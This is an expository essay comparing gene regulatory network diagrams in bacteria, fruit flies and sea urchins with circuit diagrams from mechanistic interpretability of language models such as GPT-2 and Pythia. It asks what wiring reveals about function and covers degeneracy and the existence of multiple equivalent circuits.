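Three unconnected genes have as many functions as the feed-forward loop, 64, so the figure does not mean that the loop is versatile. Nothing regulates A in the loop, so its table holds it permanently on or off. A's state then determines B's, and the two together determine C's. Every start therefore leads to the same steady state, which may be any of the eight, depending on the tables. Pairing each of the eight starts with each of the eight possible ends gives 64 functions. The same argument applies to three unconnected genes, since the loop's arrows do nothing to restrict which steady state it can reach.

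Payne and Wagner note that they did not distinguish activating arrows from inhibiting ones, and that some wirings might have fewer than 12 functions if they had. If all three arrows in the feed-forward loop activate, the genes end up either all on or all off, which leaves 16 functions instead of 64. These 16 are the same for an AND rule and an OR rule, because A and B always agree once the circuit has settled. The two rules give different results only while the circuit is changing, which is when the arabinose and flagella loops behave differently.

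The survey could not have detected this difference because, as Payne and Wagner acknowledge, their model has no rates of production or degradation and so cannot represent a delay. It also excludes oscillations, since it requires every function to end in a steady state. These simplifications do not weaken their conclusion that one wiring can have many functions, because a more detailed model would add further ways for circuits with the same arrows to differ. They also found that most functions are possible with more than one wiring.

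### What the wiring rules out

Other researchers have tried to infer less from the wiring, with more success. In *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005) studied whether a circuit returns smoothly to its steady state after a small disturbance. They examined all 13 patterns of three connected nodes and all 199 patterns of four. For each, they drew 10,000 sets of random arrow strengths, positive or negative, and random decay rates for each node's activity. They then calculated the share of cases in which the circuit settled without oscillating.

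Patterns with no feedback scored 100%, those with a single loop between two nodes scored about 40%, and all the others scored below 20%. The perfect score follows from the wiring, because without feedback the nodes can be ordered so that every arrow points forwards. A disturbance in the first node fades at that node's own decay rate, since no later node can affect it. The disturbance in the second node then fades in the same way, and so on to the last.

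This guarantee holds only for disturbances small enough that a linear approximation is accurate, and only if every node's activity decays on its own. It also does not show what a circuit does, since all eight sign combinations of the feed-forward loop have the same perfect score, although half delay a response and half speed it up.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied directly to Payne and Wagner. They used the same Boolean model and the same 104 wirings, but asked about the general shape of the behaviour instead of the exact states. One of their measures is the number of different cycle lengths that a wiring can produce, where a steady state counts as a cycle of length one. The other is basin entropy:

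*S = −Σ s_i × ln(s_i)*

Here *s_i* is the share of starting states that lead to the *i*-th steady state or cycle. The entropy is zero if every starting state leads to the same one, and it rises as the starting states divide among more steady states or cycles.

For the feed-forward loop, Ahnert and Fink found 128 ways to assign the rules. In every case, all eight starting states led to a single steady state, which is a cycle of one step, so the entropy was zero. The feedback loop has 64 assignments, but they produce only five patterns of behaviour. The average entropy of these patterns is 0.364, and their cycles have one, two, three or six steps. In one feedback circuit, two starting states do not change and the other six form two cycles of three, which gives an entropy of about 1.26.

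The two papers are compatible because they use "function" for different things. Ahnert and Fink's finding that every starting state of a feed-forward loop leads to the same steady state also explains Payne and Wagner's count of 64. The finding matters to biologists because a circuit that remembers a past signal needs at least two steady states under the same conditions, and a circuit that oscillates by itself needs a cycle longer than one step. In this model, the wiring of a feed-forward loop rules out both memory and oscillation, while that of a feedback loop permits both but guarantees neither, since three of its five patterns of behaviour have a single destination.

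Wiring is better evidence of what a circuit cannot do than of what it does. But ruling out a behavior requires a complete diagram, because one missing arrow could close a feedback loop. Prill and colleagues mention the response of *E. coli* to heat, where much of the control comes from feedback through RNA and through proteins that refold or destroy other proteins. A map of transcription factors and the genes they regulate shows none of these loops.

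### Two units with the same incoming edges

These limits are less informative in a transformer, because every circuit graph of its computation for a new token is acyclic, whether or not the network has learned anything. A missing path would be informative, since a feature with no path to the output cannot affect it. But a path that is absent from a pruned graph may still exist in the network.

The delay has no direct counterpart either. The part of the Dallas graph that Lindsey and colleagues compared to a feed-forward loop has a similar arrangement of arrows, but the timing differs. In a cell, C can respond to A before B has built up. A transformer finishes computing a feature in one layer before any later layer uses it, so the direct path has no head start.

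The problem of unmarked rules does carry over, and two artificial neurons are enough to show it. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs, subtract a threshold, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both receive the inputs *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 with weights of 1. The first has a threshold of 1 and the second a threshold of 0:

*first unit = max(0, a + b − 1)*

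*second unit = max(0, a + b)*

An edge's value is the source's activation times its weight, so all four incoming edges have a value of 1. Removing inputs shows the difference:

| Inputs | First unit (threshold 1) | Second unit (threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* present | 1 | 2 |
| *a* removed | 0 | 1 |
| *b* removed | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

With inputs of 0 or 1, the first unit is active only if both inputs are present, like the arabinose genes, and the second is active if either is present, like the flagella genes. Removing *a* therefore turns off the first unit but not the second.

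In this example, the units' different outputs hint that something differs between them, but features in an attribution graph may not show even that difference. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, feature B passed on its whole input once that input exceeded its threshold. If the two units worked this way, both would have an activation of 2 on the original inputs. A reader could not tell them apart by their activations or incoming edges, even though removing *a* would still silence only the first.

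### What a graph needs to carry

To support a claim about function, a graph has to include each node's threshold, or at least the margin by which the node's input exceeds it. The first unit has a margin of 1, so removing an input worth 1 is enough to silence it. The second has a margin of 2, so it stays active after the same removal. Interpretability researchers can supply this information more easily than biologists, because they know the thresholds of a replacement model and could print them beside the nodes. Those thresholds would still describe the replacement model, which may differ from the original network.

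The graph must also specify how inputs combine, because two arrows into a node don't show whether their effects add or multiply. Features in an attribution graph add up their inputs, but other parts of a transformer do not. An attention score, for example, multiplies a query feature by a key feature, so removing either one eliminates that pair's contribution.

The third requirement is a range of validity. The AND gate label fits the first unit only while each input stays between 0 and 1. If *a* rises to 3, the unit is active without *b*. Even within that range the label is approximate, because the unit is inactive when *a* and *b* are both 0.4. Biological labels have similar limits. Yang and colleagues modelled a feed-forward loop in which A and B can each activate C but cannot bind to its gene at the same time. The loop switched on with almost no delay after a sudden signal, and it switched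 on faster than a simpler circuit when the signal changed slowly. For an attribution graph, the range depends on the frozen attention patterns. If a change to the prompt alters what the heads attend to, the weights in the graph may no longer apply.

### What interventions recover

Researchers can use experiments to recover some of the information missing from the graph. Removing *a* alone shows that the two units differ. To identify the rule, researchers also have to remove *b*, because a unit that becomes inactive without *a* might depend on *a* alone. Ten inputs, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, so in practice researchers can test only some of them.

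The intervention also has to be large enough to bring one of the units to its threshold. If *a* falls by only 10%, both units lose exactly 0.1, because they respond to small changes at the same rate. Methods that estimate edge importance from gradients use this rate, so they would give *a* the same score for both units. The result also depends on the test conditions. If *b* were 3 instead of 1, the first unit would stay active without *a*.

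The same reasoning applies to the two paths from Dallas to "Austin", one direct and one through Texas. The rule at the "Austin" node is known: the paths' contributions to its score add up. But whether the model needs both paths depends on the scores of competing words, which the edges into "Austin" don't show. Suppose that each path adds 2 to the score, nothing else contributes, and the next-best word has a score of 3 (invented figures). "Austin" wins by 4 to 3, and removing either path makes it lose. If the next-best word instead has a score of 1, "Austin" wins with either path alone.

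In the second case, a researcher who removed one path at a time would see the same answer each time and might conclude that neither path matters. Removing both would correct the mistake, because the score for "Austin" would fall to zero and the answer would change to the other word.

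## How many different diagrams can fit one behaviour?

If either path to "Austin" is enough by itself, the model can lose the other and still give that answer. Biologists call this degeneracy, which means that structurally different parts or circuits can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it occurs throughout biology. In the genetic code, for example, several triplets of letters can stand for the same building block of protein. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, in which the spare part is a copy of the original, like a car's spare wheel.

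Degeneracy is a problem for anyone inferring a diagram from a behaviour, because a diagram that fits may be one of many.

### Nerve circuits and gene circuits

A small group of nerve cells in crabs and lobsters drives stomach muscles by firing repeatedly in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron acts on another. Each neuron and synapse had five or six possible settings, which gave 5^6 × 6^4 = 20,250,000 versions of the circuit. Versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

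The versions differed mainly in connection strengths and electrical properties, which a plain wiring diagram leaves out. A biologist who knew the wiring and had recorded the rhythm still couldn't work out these settings.

Simulations show which settings could work, but real animals may use only some of them. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. Later simulations confirmed that many different settings can produce a similar rhythm. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all the circuits in one set had the same firing order and similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. However, according to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*,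 the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves.

Circuits with the same behaviour can also differ in their wiring. In Payne and Wagner's survey of three-gene circuits, 77% of the 32,399 possible functions could come from more than one wiring. On average, 89% of the 104 wirings could produce a given function with just one starting state, so observing one such response rules out very few diagrams.

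Observing more responses rules out many more wirings. On average, only 42% of the wirings could produce a given pair of responses, and almost every combination of many responses fitted just one wiring. So the number of diagrams that fit "one behaviour" depends on how many responses the researcher includes in it.

### Every explanation of a toy network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in artificial networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained multi-layer perceptrons on logical functions with true-or-false inputs. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts, they then listed all the candidate explanations, both by finding a circuit and then working out which algorithm it follows, and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

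Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

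Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can deliberately search for a second circuit that differs from the first.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, in which the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". They used a method called DiscoGP, which gives every edge an adjustable score and learns which edges to keep. They ran each circuit alone, setting everything the other edges would have carried to zero. They call a subgraph that still works under these conditions a "sheaf", but it also counts as a circuit in the sense used here.

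After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges. The search minimised the following sum, in which the λs are weights that the researcher chooses:

*errors on the task + λ₁ × edges kept + λ₂ × success of the leftover edges + λ₃ × edges reused from the first circuit*

The third term favours circuits that the rest of the network cannot do without. The search found a second circuit that did the task perfectly:

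| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges in the model | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of all the other edges without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would be right 50% of the time. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, but two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46 edges.

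The circuits overlap more in their nodes than in their edges, sharing 64.2% of nodes. But each circuit uses about 70% of the model's nodes, so two random selections of that size would share about 54%. Neither figure shows whether the circuits do the same thing.

The penalty made the circuits more different, but they differed without it too. Circuits from two searches that varied only in their random starting values shared 18.5% of their edges. After 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 edges had appeared in every circuit, compared with 11 with the penalty. On eight other tests of grammar and computer code, pairs of circuits found with the penalty shared 5% to 11% of their edges, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

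### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues next looked for a small core that all the circuits need. They took edges that many circuits had in common and searched them for the smallest set that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself:

*input → first MLP → attention head 10.7 → output*

The label 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

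| Edges removed | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The behaviour survives the removal of any one of these edges, but not of any two. An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance, so the model came to favour the wrong name, which a loss of information alone would not explain.

The wiring of this chain suggests how it gets the answer. The chain supplies the content that head 10.7 passes on, but sends nothing to the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends. The head must therefore distribute its attention the same way on every prompt, presumably evenly. Wang and colleagues had found that in the normal model this head lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. If it attends to every word equally, it will lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which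 occurs once.

This explanation is an inference from the wiring. If it is right, the chain only counts names, while the intact model uses several groups of heads to direct attention to the correct name. A search for edges that give correct answers can evidently return a shortcut that contributes little to the model's usual computation.

The evidence that a circuit can do the task without any of the three edges is weaker. When Chen and colleagues removed these edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded the edges never produced a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found accurate circuits without the three edges only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. The right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either half by using position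 alone, without solving the original task.

### A counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues propose that low-overlap circuits are to be expected in any large model, and they call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. Their argument treats each edge as adding a roughly fixed contribution to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. It then goes as follows:

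1. Divide the possible outputs into small bins, so that any two outputs in the same bin are nearly equal.
2. Count the circuits of a given size. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin.
3. If some bin holds enough circuits, at least two of them must have few edges in common.
4. If the right answer leads the others by a wide enough margin, the small difference between two outputs in the same bin does not change the answer.

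The argument makes it plausible that such circuits exist, but does not prove it for GPT-2. The counting shows that two circuits agree with each other, but the argument also assumes that they agree with the full model.

The proof's guarantee also stops applying to GPT-2 small when the test set has more than 155 prompts. The proof allows one removable edge for each head and each MLP, which makes 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. The number of bins at least doubles with every prompt, so beyond 155 prompts there are more bins than circuits. A finer graph would raise this limit, but the searches on GPT-2 are better evidence in any case.

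### Circuits for rare and common words

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits. More often, researchers compare circuits from two kinds of input and take a difference as a sign that the model handles the inputs differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether that inference is reliable.

The main task was to copy from a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The prompts used real words instead of letters, and all the words in a prompt were about equally common in the model's training text. The researchers used four frequency bands and a fifth, mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which are openly available language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

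The circuits did differ by band. In the four larger models, those for rare words were consistently bigger, and circuits from the same band had slightly more edges in common than circuits from different bands. But two runs on the same band already differed almost as much:

| Model | Shared edges, same band | Shared edges, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
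| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

The last column comes from a more direct test, in which the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, so edges "for rare words" helped almost as much with common words. The small advantage on their own band largely disappeared when the researchers replaced missing activations with zeros instead of values from another prompt, so it may be a side effect of the ablation method.

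In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, though an individual circuit may lack some of these edges. The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of performance in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. They still included most of a known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before each word and others use that record to find what followed the current word last time.

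A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result, with between 94% and 99% of the benefit carrying over to other bands. Unlike in the larger experiment, the circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger.

### Scoring a circuit by its edges or its nodes

These results depend on how strictly researchers score a circuit. Suppose a circuit includes only one of the 50 edges leaving an attention head. An edge-level test keeps that edge and ablates the other 49, while a source-level test keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

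Most circuit studies have used something like the second test, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. That test raised the apparent accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect because the test includes edges that the search rejected. Two circuits with the same heads but different connections may also come out almost identical.

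A method that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. Each model had to copy from the prompt after one opening symbol and answer from a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs.

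ACDC then found circuits for the two rules that shared only 21% of their edges, whereas circuits from repeated runs on the same rule shared 79%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though natural differences in a large model may be subtler. It could not detect differences between token positions, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions at once.

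### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Since repeated searches disagree, one remedy is to keep only what they agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. They delete examples at random from the data set that defines the behaviour, run a discovery method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, called τ. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include it would then stay the same after up to *r* additions, deletions or replacements in the data set:

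*r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down*

Here *p* is the probability of deleting each example. In most of the experiments on image models, *p* was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, which gives *r* = 1. If *p* were 0.9, *r* would be 5, but the discovery method would run on far fewer examples.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the ordinary method needed 30% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, while the certified version needed 13%. In an image model, certified circuits kept about half as many neurons and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%. The neurons they left out often responded to things that appear alongside the object, such as the wrist beneath a digital watch.

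Stability does not make a circuit unique. The guarantee covers changes to the examples only while the discovery method stays fixed. Adding a penalty on overlap changes the method, and the new method could still find another circuit for the same behaviour that shares few edges with the certified one. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

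### Compensation after ablation

A model can also change how it computes an answer when researchers disable part of it. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do little on ordinary prompts but help supply the right name after the usual heads are ablated. McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation between layers, which they called the hydra effect.

This kind of compensation hides part of a head's contribution. In a hypothetical case, if a head adds 3 to the score of the right name and backup heads add 2 when it is removed, the measured drop in the score is only 1.

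Chen and colleagues argue that backups cannot explain their two circuits, because both are active when the model runs normally. But their main evidence comes from running each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero. This intervention is far larger than ablating a few heads, and the remaining parts may behave quite differently under it. Later components receive much less input than usual, and an edge whose effect other edges normally cancel may now determine the answer.

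A larger model provides better evidence of parallel routes. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found several paths in Llama-2 7B that supplied the answer at the same time while the model reasoned step by step. Each path drew on a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the reasoning the model had already produced.

### One mechanism or many?

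Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has many competing and partly redundant mechanisms for a task, and that each circuit is one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a different reading, in which the model has one mechanism at a coarser level than individual edges. For example, two circuits might use different MLPs to send the same head the information that "John" occurs twice. Their edges would differ, but a description of what each step achieves would be the same for both. On this reading, a pruning method returns one of many equivalent diagrams of that mechanism.

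When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though the model still had 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, along with about 30,000 others. This result counts against two fully independent mechanisms. If B were a separate mechanism at work in the intact model, it should have kept supplying the right name. Perhaps B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or perhaps the other edges interfere with it. Either way, B's perfect score in isolation does not show that it does the task inside the model.

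Part of the variety also comes from defining the task narrowly. With a method called Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the search was based only on the choice between the two names. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%, which still left most of the edges different. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second search keeps extra edges unrelated to the task. That may be true, but Payne and Wagner's gene circuits also had fewer workable wirings when they had to do more.

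For copying, the evidence favours one coarser mechanism. Edges from one frequency band worked on the others, and the same tests did find clear differences in the models trained on two rules. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the last position with its state from a prompt in a different band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as with a prompt from the same band. However, these swaps took place late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, so two different computations could also pass this test if they stored their answers in the same form.

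A coarser description will not always be unique either, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fitted the same toy network. Researchers would need a way to tell whether two descriptions differ in substance. Sun and Toneva offer a partial one for comparing whole models. They alter the parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged, and check whether the two models' internal activations still resemble each other.

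They tried this on transformers built to follow six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. So whether two sorting algorithms count as one mechanism or two depends on how much detail the researcher cares about.

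For the indirect object task, the question remains open. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that its results could mean either that the model has several independent pathways or that the search method picks among equivalent subgraphs, and that only targeted ablation of several circuits could distinguish these explanations. In GPT-2, researchers could take two circuits, A and B, and first measure how much each one's edges contribute to the right name on ordinary prompts, with nothing removed. They could then remove the edges found only in A, those found only in B, and finally both sets. If the model has two working mechanisms, it should still choose the right name after either of the first two removals and fail only after the third.

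## What turned biological diagrams into explanations?

When many diagrams fit one behaviour, biologists need a way to rule most of them out. Researchers studying bacteria, fruit flies and sea urchins did this by adding details the arrows left out, such as reaction rates, logic rules and time delays, and then working out consequences that nobody could see in the drawing. For example, a diagram of the body's daily clock can include all its genes, proteins and feedback loops, but Brigandt, Green and O'Malley point out in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation* that only a mathematical model shows whether they produce a lasting rhythm.

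### Exact adaptation in bacteria

*E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs and occasionally tumbling, which points it in a new direction. Receptors on its surface control how often it tumbles. When an attractant such as a nutrient binds to them, they become less active, so the bacterium tumbles less often. If the attractant stays at the new level, the tumbling rate returns to what it was before. This return, called adaptation, leaves the bacterium ready to respond to the next change.

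A diagram of the system shows two enzymes acting on the receptors. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups, which make a receptor more active, and CheB removes them. A reader can see that extra methyl groups might offset the attractant's effect, but not whether they offset it completely.

Barkai and Leibler supplied the missing rule in 1997. In a simplified version of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *R*, and CheB works only on active receptors, so it removes them at a rate proportional to the number of active receptors, *A*:

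*rate of change of methylation = R − kA*

Methylation stops changing only when *R* equals *kA*, so the steady activity is *R/k*, regardless of the amount of attractant. With invented figures of 3 methyl groups per second for *R* and 0.1 for *k*, the steady state has 30 active receptors. If an attractant cuts this to 10, CheB removes only 1 methyl group per second while CheR still adds 3. Methylation therefore rises and reactivates receptors until 30 are active again.

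The result depends on what controls how fast CheB removes methyl groups. If CheB removed them in proportion to their number, regardless of receptor activity, methylation would settle at the same level with or without the attractant. Nothing would compensate for the attractant, and activity would stay low. A plain drawing of two enzymes acting on a receptor looks the same whether or not removal depends on receptor activity.

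According to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, adaptation is precise under any formula in which methylation slows down and methyl removal speeds up as activity rises, and neither rate depends directly on the attractant. For any values of the kinetic constants, the two rates are then equal at only one level of activity, though that level depends on the constants. In the example, doubling *R* would raise the steady activity from 30 to 60, but the bacterium would still return to 60 after any stimulus. The equation shows, as the arrows alone could not, that changes in the cell's chemistry should alter the steady activity but not the precision of adaptation.

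Lander (2004) recounts in *A Calculus of Purpose* that Leibler's group went on to show that real bacteria adapt in this robust way. Another group later identified the principle as integral feedback control, which engineers also use, and proved that no other feedback strategy could make adaptation robust enough. In these bacteria, the methylation level is a running total of the gap between the actual activity and its steady value, so it keeps changing until the gap is zero.

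Perfect adaptation is an idealisation, because each receptor has only four or five methylation sites and cannot compensate once they are all full. A more detailed model by Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, gave precise adaptation over several orders of magnitude of attractant concentration. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be enough for them.

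### Stripes in the fruit fly embryo

The fruit fly embryo develops 14 segments. Early signals mark out a pattern that repeats every four rows of cells. One row turns on the gene *wingless*, the next turns on *engrailed*, and the other two turn on neither. The signals soon fade, and the segment polarity genes have to maintain the pattern. Biologists had already drawn a diagram of how these genes interact. Wingless protein turns on *engrailed* in neighbouring cells. Those cells make a protein called Hedgehog, which promotes *wingless* in the cells next to them.

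In 2000, George von Dassow and colleagues turned a diagram of five of these genes into differential equations. The equations had nearly 50 parameters, such as binding strengths and the lifetimes of molecules. Nobody had measured these, and the plausible values for most of them spanned several orders of magnitude, so the team picked values at random and checked whether the simulated embryo kept its stripes.

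With only the well-established interactions, they found no values that worked. This was because Wingless spreads equally in both directions, so it should turn on *engrailed* on both sides of its stripe, but a real embryo has *engrailed* on one side only. The team added two links for which there was already some evidence: *wingless* promotes its own activity, and a fragment of the protein Cubitus interruptus represses *engrailed*.

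The new model formed the right pattern for 1,192 of 240,000 random parameter sets, or about 1 in 200. That is a high rate, because each set contained 48 random values. If each value had an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, about 1 in 160 sets would work (0.9^48). If each had only a 10% chance, 1 in 10^48 would. In most of the working sets, the team could also change a single parameter tenfold or more without losing the pattern.

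The share of random settings that work is only one measure of robustness. Dayarian, Chaves and colleagues (2009) used the same network to show, in *Shape, Size, and Robustness*, that the shape of the region of working settings matters as well as its volume. In a long, thin region, for example, many working settings are close to ones that fail.

The simulations had shown that the network was robust but not why. Ingolia (2004), in *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network*, traced the robustness to the two added links, because each completes a positive feedback loop. Such a loop can make a cell bistable, meaning that it has two stable states and stays in whichever one it starts in. For *wingless*, this requires a threshold *K*, the level of Wingless protein at which the gene turns itself on, to lie between two other levels:

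*Wingless in a neighbouring cell < K < Wingless in a cell with the gene on*

The stripe dies out if *K* is too high and spreads if it is too low. Ingolia wrote this condition as two rules and added two more for *engrailed*: Wingless from neighbouring cells must be strong enough to sustain it, and the repressor must be strong enough to keep it off elsewhere. He then tested the rules on 25,000 random parameter sets.

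| Parameter sets | Share that formed the pattern |
|---|---|
| All | 0.61% |
| Those that satisfied the four rules | 6.8% |
| Those that satisfied the rules, with more realistic starting levels of two other genes | 41% |

More than 90% of the sets that worked satisfied all four rules. Bistability is therefore close to necessary in this model but not sufficient, because a cell can have the right stable states and still end up in the wrong one. Changing only the starting point raised the figure from 6.8% to 41%.

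This understanding also exposed an error in the 2000 model. When the cells of a real embryo divide, the *wingless* stripe stays one cell wide. A cell needs Hedgehog from the neighbouring *engrailed* stripe to keep *wingless* on, so daughter cells that end up further away stop expressing it. In the model, a cell with *wingless* on keeps it on without Hedgehog, so the stripe gets wider with each division. Ingolia found no parameter values that prevented this.

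He therefore changed the model's wiring. Newer experiments suggested that *engrailed* and another gene, *sloppy-paired*, repress each other, so he replaced the repression by the Cubitus interruptus fragment with this mutual repression. He also made *wingless* depend on Hedgehog. In the revised model, 9.6% of random parameter sets formed the pattern, and 1.7% also kept the stripes narrow after cell division.

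So one of the two links that made the first model work was probably wrong, even though the model was very robust. Its robustness was good evidence that the embryo uses some form of positive feedback, but poor evidence of which molecules are involved. The wiring also doesn't guarantee the pattern, since more than 90% of random settings failed even in the better model.

### A logic model of the sea urchin embryo

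During the first 30 hours of a sea urchin embryo's development, about 50 regulatory factors control which cells become gut, skeleton and other internal tissues. Eric Davidson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology mapped this network by disturbing each factor in turn and measuring the effect on all the others. The resulting diagram showed which genes act on which, but not when or where each gene would be on.

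To find out, Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned the diagram into a Boolean (on-or-off) model. In slides for KITP, a physics institute in California, Davidson explained that equations with reaction rates would have far too many parameters for such a large network. The Boolean model needed four additions to the diagram:

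- a logic rule for each gene, such as an AND rule
- a delay between a gene turning on and its effect on the next gene
- the regulators already present in the egg, which start the process
- the positions of the groups of cells, which determine who can signal to whom

*How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?* (Istrail and Peter, 2019) uses three of the genes, *gcm*, *gatae* and *six1/2*, to show how rules and delays produce behaviour. A signal from other cells turns on *gcm*, which turns on *gatae*, which turns on *six1/2*. Without the signal, *gcm* can stay on only if its own protein and the Six1/2 protein are both present. If each step takes an hour, this feedback needs three hours to start. A four-hour signal therefore leaves all three genes on permanently. After a one-hour signal, *gcm* turns off before the Six1/2 protein appears, and the other two genes soon turn off too.

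If either protein alone were enough to sustain *gcm*, the diagram would have the same arrows, but even the one-hour signal would turn the circuit on permanently, because *gcm* could sustain itself.

Peter, Faure and Davidson used the full network to compute, hour by hour, which genes should be on in each of four regions of the embryo. *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a review on the Node, a community site for developmental biologists, reports that the results matched the observed patterns of 33 genes with two exceptions. One gene appeared in an extra region, and another stayed on too long. Davidson's *Brief Notes on the Meaning of a Genomic Control System* (2014) says the model predicted all the spatial patterns and almost all the temporal ones, which is slightly too generous if the review is right.

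The timing is impressive because the team used almost the same delay, three hours, for every step. Earlier work had calculated this delay from the speed at which sea urchin cells make RNA and protein, so the team had not chosen it to fit the result. When they tried four hours instead, the timing of many genes was badly wrong.

The team also changed the model and compared the results with earlier experiments. For example, when they turned off the gene *delta* in the model's skeleton-forming cells, neighbouring cells lost *gatae* and *gcm* and turned on several gut genes, as they do in real embryos. However, the team had based the logic rules on perturbation experiments, so some of this agreement was built in. The team also ran few such tests. *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification* counts three genetic perturbations for the sea urchin model, compared with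 over twenty mutants for its own logic model of tissue formation in the fruit fly.

A transplant experiment gave more independent evidence. Decades earlier, the embryologist Sven Hörstadius had moved skeleton-forming cells to the opposite end of an embryo, which then grew a complete second gut. Peter, Faure and Davidson imitated this by giving cells at that end the egg regulators that normally mark out skeleton-forming cells. The surrounding cells formed three rings, one with the gene activity of mesoderm (the middle tissue layer) and the other two with that of the two kinds of gut tissue. A reader could not work out this result from the arrows alone, because it depends on which cells are next to each other.

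The model also implied that losing *delta* would affect two further genes, a prediction nobody had tested when the review appeared. Researchers have since tested logic rules more directly in another animal, the sea squirt. *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* gives a rule with several alternative conditions, each of which should turn on the gene *Nodal*. The gene is normally off in 16-cell embryos, but when researchers created the conditions artificially at that stage, it turned on in the cells that the rule predicted.

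### One wiring with several behaviours

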